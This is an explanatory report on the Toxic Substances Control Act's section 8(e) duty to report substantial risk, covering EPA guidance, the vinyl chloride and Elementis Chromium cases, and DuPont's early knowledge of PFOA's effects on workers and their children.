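# The TSCA Section 8(e) Duty to Report Substantial Risk and DuPont's PFOA Case

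## What are the Toxic Substances Control Act and PFOA?

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) is the main United States law on industrial chemicals. Congress passed it in 1976, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces it. Section 8(e) requires companies to inform EPA immediately when they obtain information suggesting that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a synthetic chemical that the American company DuPont began using in 1951 to make Teflon, the nonstick plastic. In 2004 EPA charged DuPont with withholding evidence about PFOA, some of it dating from 1981. The company settled in 2005, without admitting liability, for $10.25 million in penalties and $6.25 million in projects. It was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained under any statute.

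### A law that left the proof to EPA

Until the 1970s, the federal government regulated chemicals according to how they were used or where they were released. Separate statutes covered pesticides, drugs, food additives, air emissions and wastewater. Other chemicals, from solvents to the raw materials of plastics, went largely unregulated. *To Test or Not to Test*, Creager's (2021) history of the act, puts the number of chemicals on the market at the time at roughly 60,000, with perhaps 1,000 more added each year.

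In December 1970, White House advisers circulated the first draft of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which would have required a company to show that a new chemical met test standards before selling it. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce removed that requirement, and the Senate restored a version of it, but the House and Senate twice failed to agree on a bill. Congress passed the Act only after a mass poisoning at a Virginia pesticide factory in 1975 had raised political pressure and the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the industry's trade group, had won terms it could accept.

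Under those terms, a company had to notify EPA 90 days before making a new chemical and include whatever safety data it already had, but it did not have to run any tests. Chemicals already on sale could stay on the market. EPA could order their makers to test them, but only by issuing a formal rule, and in most cases only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. To restrict or ban a chemical, EPA needed a reasonable basis to conclude that it presented or would present such a risk, and then had to choose the least burdensome restriction that gave adequate protection.

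Creager, borrowing a legal scholar's term, calls the testing provisions a Catch-22 because EPA needed evidence of likely harm before it could demand the tests that would produce such evidence. From 1976 through 2009, the agency issued rules requiring tests on only 200 of the chemicals already on the market. The review of new chemicals did not fill the gap, because most chemicals were in commerce before the reviews started in 1979 and never went through them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 1994 that this was the case for 62,000 of the about 72,000 substances on EPA's inventory.

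EPA also had little success restricting chemicals. In 1989 it tried to ban nearly all uses of asbestos, whose dangers were by then well known, but a federal court threw out the rule in 1991. Four former EPA officials, Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), recall in *Toxic Substances* that the agency's leaders and lawyers concluded that the analysis the court wanted might stop them from regulating existing chemicals at all. Congress rewrote much of the law in 2016, too late to affect DuPont's case.

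Companies held most of the information about their chemicals, while EPA had to justify any action against them. Section 8(e) was one of the few parts of the act that could get evidence from companies to EPA without EPA first having to prove something. It requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, unless they know that EPA has already been adequately informed.

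*Reporting Substantial Risks Under Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Kahan, 1978), an early guide for companies, traces the section's formula to earlier laws on consumer products and motor vehicles, which required manufacturers to give notice of dangerous defects. An important difference turned out to be that a defective tire fails in front of witnesses, while a toxic chemical may take twenty years to cause harm, and the people it harms may never learn the cause.

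### The vinyl chloride precedent

EPA officials used vinyl chloride, the gas from which manufacturers make PVC plastic, as their example before Congress. In July 1975 the agency's deputy administrator, John Quarles, told a House subcommittee that the gas had killed at least 15 Americans through angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, according to EPA's press release *Quarles Testifies on the Need for Toxic Substances Act* (1975). Quarles was mainly arguing for testing new chemicals, but Auer and colleagues also link the reporting duty to vinyl chloride, as a response to the complaint that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed known dangers.

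*Vinyl chloride*, a history by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues that relies heavily on internal industry documents, shows how slow the disclosure was. In 1954 the Manufacturing Chemists Association set a workplace limit of 500 parts per million. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote to a colleague at another manufacturer, B. F. Goodrich, that this level would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers, but the limit did not change. In the early 1970s the Italian oncologist Cesare Maltoni, partly funded by European PVC producers, found liver and kidney cancers in laboratory animals that had breathed vinyl chloride at 250 parts per million, half the permitted level.

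The European companies shared the result with their American counterparts under a written secrecy agreement. At a meeting in Washington on November 14, 1972, the representative of the British firm ICI refused to begin until everyone had cleared the note paper from the tables. Two months later, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that researches workplace hazards, issued a mandatory request for all information on the hazards of vinyl chloride. Yet when industry representatives met with NIOSH in July 1973, they mentioned an older Italian study that had found tumors at a very high dose, 30,000 parts per million, but did not mention Maltoni's study.

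Maltoni presented early results at a scientific conference in Bologna in April 1973, but it seems that no regulator noticed. A cluster of deaths ended the secrecy. On January 22, 1974, Goodrich told the government that it was investigating the deaths of three workers from angiosarcoma at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, though the company's physician had found four. NIOSH wrote afterward that the gas's potential to cause liver cancer had gone unrealized until quite recently. This was true of NIOSH itself, but the companies had known of the animal cancers for more than a year.

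The government acted quickly once it knew. Maltoni testified at a federal hearing in February 1974, and regulators cut the workplace limit to 50 parts per million in April and to 1 part per million later that year. This quick response is the best evidence in the episode that the missing information mattered. However, regulators were responding to the deaths of workers as well as rats, and nobody can say what they would have done about the rat deaths alone.

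### PFOA and Washington Works

PFOA belongs to the family of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which journalists call "forever chemicals." It is a surfactant, meaning that it behaves like a detergent. To make Teflon, a manufacturer joins molecules of tetrafluoroethylene, a gas, into long chains in water. The surfactant keeps the growing particles of plastic from clumping together. PFOA is a processing aid that the finished plastic does not need, so a factory has to recover it, release it or dump it. DuPont bought its PFOA from 3M, a Minnesota company that was a major producer of such chemicals.

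The factory in this case, Washington Works, is on the Ohio River outside Parkersburg, West Virginia, across from Ohio. DuPont used PFOA there from 1951 and disposed of some of it in nearby landfills. In 2015 the company moved its fluorochemicals business into a separate firm, Chemours.

The documents use three names for the chemical: PFOA, APFO, and C8. PFOA is the acid. APFO, or ammonium perfluorooctanoate, is the acid's ammonium salt, which DuPont put into its reactors and called C8 after the molecule's eight carbon atoms. Because the salt dissociates in water and leaves PFOA, the distinction makes no difference to anyone drinking the water, and EPA referred simply to PFOA in the memorandum explaining its settlement with DuPont.

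The carbon-fluorine bonds that make these chemicals useful in harsh conditions also keep the body from breaking down PFOA. EPA's draft risk assessment of January 2005 put its half-life in people at about 4.37 years. Someone with no further exposure would still have half the original amount after that time, and a quarter after nearly nine years. PFOA does not occur in nature, yet EPA estimated the average level in Americans' blood at about 5 parts per billion.

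Scientists know far more about PFOA's effects now than they did in 2005. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* (DeWitt, Goldenman et al., 2025) reviews the evidence. Much of it comes from a health project that covered nearly 70,000 people from the communities around the plant and was funded by DuPont's settlement of a residents' lawsuit. The project found probable links to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, thyroid disease and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has since classed PFOA as a known human carcinogen, and in 2024 EPA set an enforceable drinking water limit of 4 parts per trillion. DuPont had none of this information in the 1980s, so a fair judgment of what it should have reported has to start from what it had then.

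### The parties and the dates

DuPont, the accused, used PFOA, and 3M supplied it. According to Auer and colleagues, EPA first took notice of this group of chemicals in the late 1990s because of substantial-risk reports on PFOS, a close relative of PFOA that 3M made for its Scotchgard fabric protector. EPA prosecuted the case against DuPont and, in a sense, also served as the court. A TSCA penalty case goes first to an administrative law judge, an official within the agency who hears the evidence and can set a penalty. Judge Gunning filled that role in this case. The Environmental Appeals Board, also part of EPA, hears appeals from the judge's decisions and had to approve the settlement.

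The sixth is Robert Bilott, a lawyer at Taft, Stettinius & Hollister in Cincinnati. He represented people living near the plant in a class action over their drinking water and obtained DuPont's internal papers through that lawsuit. EPA's case began with material he sent to the agency.

Most of the dates in this timeline, and the descriptions of what DuPont knew, come from EPA's settlement memorandum. They are the agency's account, which DuPont never challenged at a full hearing.

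| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1951 | DuPont begins using PFOA at Washington Works |
| October 11, 1976 | President Ford signs TSCA, including section 8(e) |
| 1981 | DuPont obtains blood data showing that PFOA passes from pregnant workers to their babies |
| 1987 | DuPont learns that tap water near the plant exceeds its own exposure guideline for PFOA |
| February 1991 | EPA announces the Compliance Audit Program, an offer to settle past failures to report |
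| October 3, 1996 | A consent order settles DuPont's past section 8(e) violations under that program |
| June 6, 1997 | DuPont answers an EPA request for known toxicological information on PFOA and leaves out the 1981 blood data |
| March 6, 2001 | Bilott sends EPA copies of DuPont's documents |
| July 8, 2004 | EPA files its first complaint against DuPont |
| December 6, 2004 | EPA files a second complaint, over blood tests of twelve residents |
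| December 2005 | DuPont and EPA settle all eight counts |

### Findings and incidents

Section 8(e) imposes a finding-based duty to report, which begins when a company obtains evidence of risk, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed. An incident-based duty, by contrast, begins when harm or some defined event has occurred, such as a crash, a spill or a death. Kahan notes EPA's position that information can "reasonably support" the existence of a substantial risk well before it proves one, and that the company must report at that earlier stage. Actual injuries also count as evidence, and the more than 20,000 submissions that EPA received between 1977 and 2016 include worker deaths alongside toxicity test results.

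The vinyl chloride case shows the practical difference between a finding-based and an incident-based duty to report. A finding-based duty would have applied to the American companies by November 14, 1972, when they heard about Maltoni's animal results. An incident-based duty would not have applied until someone connected the deaths in Louisville with the gas, and Goodrich reported those deaths in January 1974, fourteen months later. The delay could have been longer with a more common cancer. Angiosarcoma of the liver is so rare, with 20 to 30 cases a year in the United States, that a physician was bound to notice four cases in one factory eventually.

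PFOA offers no such signal. Kidney cancer, thyroid disease and high cholesterol are common and have many causes, so no single patient's case reveals the water supply as the cause. The pattern emerged only from a study of tens of thousands of people. A rule that applies only after an incident may never apply to a hazard like this, because nobody will recognize the incident when it happens.

A finding-based duty has its own weakness because it relies on judgment. A death is a fairly plain fact, but competent people can dispute whether a set of blood samples "reasonably supports" a conclusion of substantial risk. The first people to consider that question work for the company that would suffer if the answer were yes.

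When the maker of a product also studies its dangers, in chemicals or any other industry, it decides which tests to run, sees the results first and chooses which to pass on. A regulator cannot ask by name for a study it has never heard of, and a broad request helps only if the company answers it in full. In 1997 EPA asked DuPont for what was known about the toxicity of PFOA. The reply did not indicate that human data were missing, and EPA received those data four years later from a lawyer in Cincinnati.

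## What must a company report under section 8(e), and when?

Section 8(e) is a single sentence, and a company's duty depends on how one reads a few phrases in it. Congress did not define when a company "obtains" information, what information "reasonably supports the conclusion" of a "substantial risk," how soon the company must act to "immediately inform" EPA, or when it has "actual knowledge" that EPA "has been adequately informed" already. Companies had to comply from January 1, 1977, more than a year before EPA finished explaining how it read these phrases.

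EPA published that explanation as a policy statement in March 1978. It later revised parts of the statement and reprinted all of it in the Federal Register (2003), the government's official journal. EPA still directs companies to that version. Its web page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* answers common questions and provides much of the practical detail.

### Who has to report

The duty falls on businesses and individuals that manufacture, import, process or distribute chemicals. EPA's definition of a "person" also includes states, cities and federal agencies. The duty covers chemicals that are not on sale, including those manufactured for research and development and those a company makes only for use inside its own plant.

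Independent laboratories and consultants have no duty to report unless they are in the chemical business themselves. EPA puts the responsibility on the client, so a contract laboratory that finds tumors in rats can send its results to the client and leave the client to inform EPA.

Officers and employees who can appreciate the significance of a finding have a personal duty to report it. A company can relieve most of them of that duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, which EPA describes in the Federal Register notice. The company should tell employees what to submit and to whom, and warn them of the federal penalties for failing to report. After an employee submits information, the company should promptly tell the employee in writing whether it sent the information to EPA. If it did not, it should also inform the employee of the right to go to EPA directly, which another section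 of the act protects. The executives in charge of compliance remain personally liable whatever procedure the company adopts.

If a company follows this advice and decides not to report a finding, at least one employee will know about the decision and have a letter explaining how to report the finding anyway.

### When a company "obtains" information

In EPA's view, a company obtains information as soon as any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. For a toxicity study, that person is usually a staff toxicologist. The reporting period starts when the toxicologist sees the results, even if managers do not discuss them for another month. It can also start before the study ends, because EPA expects companies to report preliminary results where appropriate.

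A company may also be responsible for information that nobody on its staff has read, because EPA includes whatever a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to know. EPA says the law does not require companies to search for information or make extraordinary efforts to get it, but that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse. A company therefore cannot avoid its duty to report by leaving a laboratory's results unread.

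The 1978 policy also required a company to report information from before 1977 if the company became aware of it again after the law took effect, for instance because someone brought it up at a meeting or because the company was assessing the chemical's hazards. The company had 60 days from the policy's publication to report it.

### Evidence short of proof

Because the duty begins before there is proof of harm, the evidence doesn't have to show how large the risk is, but it should reliably connect the effect with the chemical. For example, if rats given a chemical develop liver damage that gets worse as the dose goes up, and untreated rats stay healthy, the study connects the damage with the chemical. The company has to report this even though nobody knows yet whether workers who breathe much smaller amounts will suffer the same damage.

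Companies have asked EPA whether they should submit animal data whenever the results are positive, or only once they have determined that there is a substantial risk. EPA answers on its web page that the decision should not depend in any way on a judgment about how relevant the findings are to people. A company that believes a tumor occurs only in rats can say so in its report, but it cannot withhold the report for that reason.

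Animal experiments, epidemiological studies (which compare disease across groups of people) and environmental monitoring can each support a report on its own. Test-tube studies are further removed from a living body, so a company may consider whether other evidence supports them before deciding whether to report. Less controlled evidence, such as medical surveys and workers' complaints, usually has to show a pattern, but a single case of cancer, birth defects or death is enough if it strongly implicates one chemical or a few.

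Mild symptoms may be reportable when combined with other evidence. EPA gives the example of a group of workers who feel dizzy while handling a chemical. The dizziness alone would probably not be reportable, but if early laboratory results also show that the chemical disturbs the nervous system, the two together may be.

Companies objected to some of this in 1993, when EPA proposed new guidance on contamination. Several argued that the statute requires contamination to "present" a substantial risk, and that a speculative "may present" was not enough. The wording supports them to a degree, since other parts of the act, such as the provisions on testing, use "may present," and Congress presumably chose the stronger verb here on purpose. But the verb comes after "reasonably supports the conclusion that," so a company needs only reasonable support for thinking that the risk is present. EPA gave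 a similar answer. It agreed to limit contamination reports to chemicals "known" to cause serious harm, and explained that an effect is known if the information reasonably supports the view that the chemical can cause it.

### What makes a risk substantial

Under EPA's definition, a risk is substantial if it causes considerable concern, given how serious the effect is and whether it has already happened or how likely it is to happen. The test does not consider the chemical's economic benefits or the costs of restricting it. This made it easier to apply than the "unreasonable risk" test for restricting a chemical, which required EPA to weigh costs.

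The more serious the effect, the less the company needs to know about who might be exposed. EPA ranks cancer, birth defects, mutations, death and serious or prolonged incapacitation as the most serious effects, and for these it presumes exposure simply because the chemical is in commerce. For less serious effects, the company must also consider how many people or other organisms are exposed to the chemical, and at what levels.

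| Kind of information | What makes it reportable | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, birth defects, mutations, death or serious incapacitation, or evidence that the chemical can cause them | The effect itself, since EPA presumes exposure | 30 calendar days |
| Effects on the environment, such as a marked build-up in fish or damage to relations between species | The effect, together with significant exposure or the potential for it | 30 calendar days |
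| Contamination that is not an emergency | Widespread and previously unsuspected presence of a chemical known to cause serious harm, with significant exposure that has occurred or probably will | 30 calendar days, or no section 8(e) report if the company reports within 90 days under certain other laws |
| Emergency contamination | A serious threat to people, or of large-scale destruction among other organisms | By telephone, as soon as the company knows |

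EPA has set numerical thresholds for some findings. Toxicologists measure short-term poisoning by the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. According to the agency's web page, a chemical with an oral LD50 below 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is highly toxic, and the company should report the result whatever the exposure. Between 50 and 500 milligrams, it should take exposure into account, and above 500 it does not have to report. EPA also gives figures for build-up in the environment. For example, a company should report a concentration in fish more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water after 30 days if widespread exposure is possible and the chemical has any non-trivial adverse effect.

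There is no such number for most of the effects that matter. The company initially judges what counts as "serious" incapacitation or "significant" exposure.

Information about exposure can be reportable by itself if the chemical's toxicity is already known. For example, EPA says a company should report blood or urine tests that show previously unknown levels of exposure in people to a chemical with known serious toxic effects. The company does not have to report levels within the range that government health surveys have found in the general population.

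EPA has had the most trouble defining when companies must report contamination of soil and water. In its 1978 policy, EPA asked companies to report "widespread and previously unsuspected distribution" of a chemical in the environment, and companies complained that they could not tell what this covered. EPA suspended that part of the guidance in 1991 and took twelve years to replace it. In 1993 comments on a draft, 49 companies and trade associations asked for more "bright lines," and some wanted a decision tree.

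The final version gave them some of what they wanted. It confirms that companies do not have to report a chemical's presence in the environment unless there is also evidence of serious toxicity and of exposure. It also lets companies use official limits as a guide. For example, they do not have to report contamination at or below the federal limit for drinking water, but they should examine contamination more closely if it exceeds a level that triggers regulation. This does not help a company whose chemical has no official limit, as was the case for PFOA throughout the 1980s and 1990s.

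EPA applied the new contamination guidance only from June 3, 2003, so a company did not have to search its files for earlier contamination data. But if it obtained new data after that date, and the old and new data together met the test, it had to report.

### How fast is "immediately"?

In its 1978 policy, EPA took "immediately" to mean within 15 working days. In 2003 it extended the period to 30 calendar days. The count starts the day after the company obtains the information, and EPA must receive the report by the thirtieth day.

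Thirty days is a generous reading of "immediately." EPA said that companies had asked for more time and that its experience with the reports had convinced it the delay would do no harm. It also cited a federal paperwork regulation under which agencies should not normally require a written response in less than 30 days. EPA acknowledged that section 8(e) would have justified a shorter deadline. The extra time is probably harmless for a finding about cancer, which takes years to develop. EPA estimated that a first report takes a company 27 hours on average and a follow-up 5 hours, so companies do not need a month to prepare one.

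The report need only identify the chemical, summarize the adverse effects, and give the source of the information along with any supporting data. If the company learns more afterward, it has another 30 days to send that in. It also has 30 days to answer any written questions from EPA.

In an emergency, such as a burst tank sending a toxic chemical toward a town's water intake, the company must telephone EPA or the National Response Center, the government's 24-hour line for spills, as soon as it knows. Since 2003 it has not had to follow the call with a written report. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, wanted EPA to define an emergency as a significant threat that is imminent or already present and needs immediate action. EPA replied that its guidance already drew that distinction because it applied only to contamination that "seriously threatens" people or the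 environment.

A company has the ordinary 30 days to report contamination that is not an emergency, such as a slow leak it discovers in the groundwater. Many other laws also require companies to report contamination, and EPA did not want duplicate reports. If another federal law requires the company to report the contamination to the government within 90 days, it can report under that law instead of section 8(e). Industry figures showed that roughly 70 percent of the other reporting requirements had deadlines of 90 days or less.

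### What companies need not report

The statute excuses a company from reporting only if the company has "actual knowledge" that EPA has been adequately informed of the risk. EPA holds companies responsible for risks that a prudent person would have known about, but a company that assumes EPA must have heard of a risk is not excused.

EPA has made the exception easier to use by listing the sources it considers already available to it. A company does not have to report information it obtained entirely from EPA's own studies, another federal agency's public reports, scientific journals and databases, or American newspapers and broadcasts. Part of the reason is that a manufacturer that reads a news story about another company's research cannot judge the result without the underlying study, and the company that did the research has its own duty to report.

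The exemption is narrower for scientific conferences. It covers a public meeting in the United States if the information appears in a journal or database within 90 days, and it also covers meetings where EPA is a sponsor or its staff present the results. If these conditions had been in force in 1973, the American vinyl chloride manufacturers could not have cited Maltoni's talk in Bologna as a reason for their silence.

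A report to another authority satisfies section 8(e) only if EPA can expect to see it. Telling a state agency is enough when the state is running a program under one of EPA's own statutes, but not when the requirement comes only from state or local law, because EPA might not get the information in time. A company also cannot rely on having told the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a contaminated product, since the commission deals only with consumers and the same chemical may endanger factory workers or a river.

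A company also need not report contamination at a site that someone else controls, at a foreign site that does not threaten the United States, or at a site already under an official cleanup.

The exemption that has mattered most in litigation covers information that corroborates what is already well established. Without an exemption like this, companies would have to file a notice of substantial risk for every new experiment on asbestos. EPA defines corroborating information as information that substantially duplicates or confirms a well-recognized serious effect of the chemical. It says a new finding should match earlier ones in several respects, including the dose, the route of exposure, the species, the time before the effect appears, and the effect's nature and severity.

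### A binding duty and optional guidance

The duty to report under section 8(e) comes from the statute, and a company that breaks it faces civil penalties and possibly criminal prosecution. Everything EPA has written about the section is advice that, as the agency acknowledges in the Federal Register notice, binds neither companies nor EPA. EPA can change this guidance without asking for comment.

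Other parts of section 8 direct EPA to write rules about the records companies keep and the data they submit, but section 8(e) does not. DuPont cited this omission in its defense, arguing that Congress had given EPA no rulemaking power for this section. EPA thinks it could adopt procedural rules on how and where to send reports, but it has not claimed that it could define "substantial risk" by rule.

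If DuPont is right, EPA has to prove that the information met the terms of the statute, not just that the company ignored the guidance. The company can argue that EPA has misread the statute. A judge may well find EPA's reading persuasive, especially one that it has published and held to since 1978, but does not have to adopt it. Even if EPA added the bright lines that companies asked for to its guidance, they would not settle a case.

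A company that finds EPA's guidance vague still has to decide whether its evidence reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk. Congress wrote section 8(e) to apply on its own, and it was in force for more than fourteen months before EPA issued any final guidance. The company can ask EPA, which invites such questions, but even then the agency does not treat its own guidance as decisive.

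### The Elementis Chromium case

For decades, hardly anyone tested these questions in a contested case. The decision that examined them at length went against EPA. It concerned an epidemiological study of workers exposed to hexavalent chromium, a form of chromium that causes lung cancer. Researchers completed the study in 2002, and Elementis Chromium, a manufacturer of chromium chemicals, did not report it under section 8(e). EPA opened a case in 2010. The agency's chief administrative law judge initially found that Elementis had violated section 8(e) and imposed a penalty of $2,571,800.

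Elementis appealed, and two of the Environmental Appeals Board's judges reversed the ruling on March 13, 2015, in *In re Elementis Chromium, Inc*. The law had been in force for 38 years, but according to the National Law Review's *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act TSCA 8(e) Decision* (2015), this was perhaps the first reported decision to treat liability under section 8(e) at such length.

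No one doubted that lung cancer is a serious effect, so the question was whether EPA already knew enough about the risk. EPA did not have this study, but it had long known from earlier research that hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer in workers. EPA's enforcement lawyers argued that the study still filled a gap because it covered modern plants, while the earlier research covered older ones. The Environmental Appeals Board disagreed. It read the statutory exception together with EPA's guidance on corroborating information and concluded that the study confirmed a risk about which the agency was already adequately informed.

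The statute excuses a company from reporting if EPA has been adequately informed of "such information," which could mean either the particular study or the risk it reveals. Under the first reading, EPA must have a copy of the study or at least a fair summary, while under the second, earlier studies by other people may be enough. EPA leaned toward the second, broader reading when it exempted corroborating information, and it lost to a company that relied on that guidance. The guidance may not formally bind EPA, but it is hard to penalize a company for omitting information that the agency had told everyone to leave out.

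The Board's reading is sensible as a matter of fairness, but it can leave regulators without data they need. A regulator deciding how much chromium workers may breathe already knows that the metal causes cancer, and needs to know at what exposure. A study of cleaner plants bears directly on that. EPA includes dose among the things a corroborating study should match, and advises companies to consider reporting harm at doses below those in earlier reports. A later case with a clearer difference in dose might therefore be decided differently. Until then, a company with new data on a known hazard has a reasonable argument for not reporting it.

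### A worked example

Suppose a company makes an industrial solvent and pays a contract laboratory to expose rats to the vapor for 90 days, at 20, 60 and 180 parts per million, and keep another group in clean air. Workers at the company's plant breathe about 10 parts per million on an average day. On Tuesday, March 3, the laboratory emails its draft results to the company's toxicologist. Rats in all three exposed groups have developed weakness in the hind legs, and under the microscope their nerves show damage that gets worse with the dose. The rats in clean air are healthy. Nobody expected this, and the toxicologist can find no earlier report of nerve damage from the solvent.

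The company has a duty under section 8(e) because it manufactures the chemical, but the laboratory does not. The company obtained the information on March 3, because the toxicologist read the email that day and understood what it meant. This is true even though the managers will not discuss the information until March 20 and the laboratory will not finish its report until June.

The results reasonably support a conclusion of risk. In this controlled experiment, the untreated animals stayed well and the damage increased with the dose, so the evidence ties the effect to the solvent. The company would not be justified in delaying its report even if, as its medical director might object, no worker has complained and rats are more sensitive than people.

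The risk must also be substantial. Losing the normal use of one's legs would be a serious incapacitation, and neurotoxicity is among the effects for which EPA presumes exposure. Even if exposure had to be considered, workers are breathing half the lowest dose that harmed the rats. The medical director could have made a better case that the risk was not substantial if the only finding had been a slight change in liver weight, which EPA rarely considers significant by itself.

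The exception does not apply, because the company has no knowledge that EPA has been informed of the nerve damage and there is no published work it can cite. The company must report, and EPA must receive the report by Thursday, April 2. Under the 1978 policy, the deadline would have been March 24. If the final report in June contains important new information, the company has 30 days to send it to EPA.

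The company's duty would change if several published studies, which the toxicologist knows well, had already found the same nerve damage in rats that breathed the solvent at the same concentrations, after about the same time and with the same severity. The new results would be just as alarming, and the workers would be breathing just as much of the vapor. But the study would confirm a well-established effect in every respect that EPA lists, so under the guidance and the Board's reasoning in Elementis, the company would not have to report it. EPA would probably never see the study, so the toxicologist's opinion that it contains nothing new would likely be final.

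## What did DuPont know about PFOA, and why did it not report it?

By the end of 1991, DuPont had evidence that PFOA damaged the livers of laboratory animals, was in workers' blood, had passed from a pregnant worker to her child, and was in the tap water of people living near the plant. The company had a reason each time for not filing a section 8(e) report, and some of its reasons were better than its later reputation suggests.

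### The 39 documents

Much of the public evidence about DuPont's internal research comes from Bilott's litigation papers, some of which are now in an archive at the University of California, San Francisco. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) analyzed all 39 documents in the archive, dating from 1961 to 2006, to find out what DuPont and 3M knew and when.

The researchers checked each document for six strategies that earlier studies had found in the tobacco industry and elsewhere, such as suppressing unfavorable research or shaping safety standards. They found evidence of four. They also searched the medical literature up to 2002 for papers on the toxicity of these chemicals, to see what outsiders could have known. They found 595 papers, only 66 of them published before 1980. The researchers concluded that the two companies had relied more on staying silent than on creating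 doubt.

The archive is better evidence of what DuPont knew than of what it hid. It is tiny and comes from a lawyer who was suing the company and had little reason to collect papers that made it look careful. Gaber and colleagues acknowledge the small number of documents but argue that it matters little, because they set out to demonstrate tactics rather than count them. That is partly fair. A single document can prove that DuPont had a result, but not that EPA never received it, and they still write that DuPont failed to report its internal findings as the law required. When DuPont handed over forty-one boxes of PFOA papers in 2004 and 2005, EPA found that it already had most of the information. It concluded that DuPont should have reported three of the studies that were new to EPA.

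### Signs of liver damage

In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, reported on tests in rats of the dispersing agents used to make Teflon. The most sensitive sign of toxicity was an enlarged liver, which appeared even at low doses. Hood advised workers to handle the materials with extreme care and keep them off their skin. Gaber and colleagues identify the agents as C6, C9 and ART, so the rats may have received relatives of PFOA rather than PFOA itself. It is also unclear whether a 1965 study sponsored by DuPont tested PFOA. According to DeWitt and colleagues, rats that ate a fluorinated chemical for three months developed heavier livers with larger cells, but the public copy of the report conceals the chemical's name.

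The evidence on PFOA itself becomes firmer in 1970, when an employee at Washington Works noted that Haskell Laboratory, DuPont's toxicology laboratory, had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested." In 1979 Haskell reported further tests in which rats again developed enlarged livers at low doses, and some had cloudy, ulcerated corneas for up to 42 days. Two dogs died two days after swallowing a single 450-milligram dose, and enzymes in their blood indicated cell damage.

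The 1970 note describes what a large dose does to an animal within hours or days. Around 2011, researchers established that people who had taken in small amounts for years had higher rates of certain diseases. DuPont did not know that in 1970, though it had good reason to look into it. Gaber and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they take the note as proof that the companies knew of the danger forty years before the public health community did.

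In 1978 a DuPont physician, Y. L. Power, reviewed the medical records of 31 employees who worked with C8. He found no unusual health problems, but wrote that he was "disturbed" by how many, about 60 percent, had borderline elevated results on liver tests. He did not consider the results clinically significant, and noted that 31 records were too few for a statistically valid finding. In a 1979 memo that DeWitt and colleagues cite, the plant's medical superintendent wrote that exposed workers might have positive liver tests more often than the rest of the plant, and he proposed a survey.

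Power also found that elevated liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among employees who worked near Teflon production as in a control group of employees who worked elsewhere. DuPont then had two outside laboratories re-examine the tests. Their measurements followed the same trend, but the laboratories defined the "normal" range differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive range, under which most of the worrying results counted as normal, and reported internally in 1981 that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a work-related health problem.

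The choice of range is less damning than it sounds, because a laboratory sets its normal range by testing healthy people and can set the limit too low. When 60 percent of a group exceeds the limit, a doctor may reasonably suspect the limit. The choice is also less relevant than it sounds. If exposed workers exceed the limit nearly four times as often as a control group of colleagues who took the same test, a badly placed limit cannot explain the difference. Raising the limit makes both groups look healthier but does not show whether the exposed workers' enzymes are still higher on average.

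DuPont's conclusion also did not settle whether it had to report, since section 8(e) does not require conclusive evidence. Even so, EPA never charged DuPont over the liver tests, and later studies partly supported the company. Gaber and colleagues cite a 1993 study that found no excess of deaths from liver disease, and a 1996 study, funded by 3M, that found abnormal enzymes but no clinical liver disease in exposed workers.

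### Eight pregnancies

Gaber and colleagues report that in 1980 DuPont and 3M drew up a questionnaire about their workers' pregnancies. In 1981 a 3M study of pregnant rats found abnormal eyes in the fetuses. Two scientists who assessed the study, R. E. Staples and Taisan Chiu, attributed the changes to C8.

Later work did not support the rat finding. Staples and two colleagues published a repeat study in 1984 in which C8 caused no malformations, and EPA's 2005 draft risk assessment attributed the original eye changes to how the laboratory had cut the tissue. Gaber and colleagues list the 1981 result as a confirmed finding without mentioning this later work. But the duty to report depends on the information a company has at the time, and in the spring of 1981 DuPont had a study suggesting that C8 deformed the eyes of unborn rats.

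DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to C8. In April 1981 it told employees that it had no evidence that anyone at Washington Works had been exposed to harmful levels. It also prepared an answer to questions about birth defects, which said that it knew of none caused by C8 at DuPont and would investigate further in light of 3M's results. A year earlier, a memo by the two companies had compared the chemical's toxicity to that of table salt. Even if the comparison were fair for a single dose, it left out that the body excretes salt within days but keeps PFOA for years.

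The investigation produced an undated, one-page sheet headed "C-8 Blood Sampling Results," which became the most important exhibit in EPA's case. It lists eight employees, all with C8 in their blood, and the babies they had in 1980 and 1981. Two of the babies had birth defects. According to Gaber and colleagues, one had eye defects and a single nostril, and the other had defects of the eye and tear duct. The sheet also gives C8 levels for two of the children. In one case, the mother's blood had 78 parts per billion and the umbilical cord blood had 55. Her child, born in April 1981, was normal.

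Two babies with defects in eight births is more than one would expect, even in so small a group. About 3 percent of American babies have a major birth defect, and at that rate the chance of two or more in eight births is about one in 45. Eye defects are much rarer, and the rat study had also reported eye damage. But anyone who looks at enough small groups of workers will eventually find a cluster like this by chance, and the match with the rats meant little once the rat finding did not hold up. The two births did not show that C8 causes birth defects, but they were a good reason to find out how many other women had worked with it and how their children were.

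DuPont may well have moved the women because of the findings in rats and learned about the babies afterward, although Gaber and colleagues write that it removed them because of the pregnancy survey and disguised this as a precaution. In its April statement, DuPont promised an investigation. The sheet includes a baby born that month, and EPA concluded that DuPont had the results on June 15, 1981. If DuPont did learn about the babies later, its assurance about birth defects was true, or at least not knowingly false, when the company wrote it, but that would not excuse leaving it uncorrected in June.

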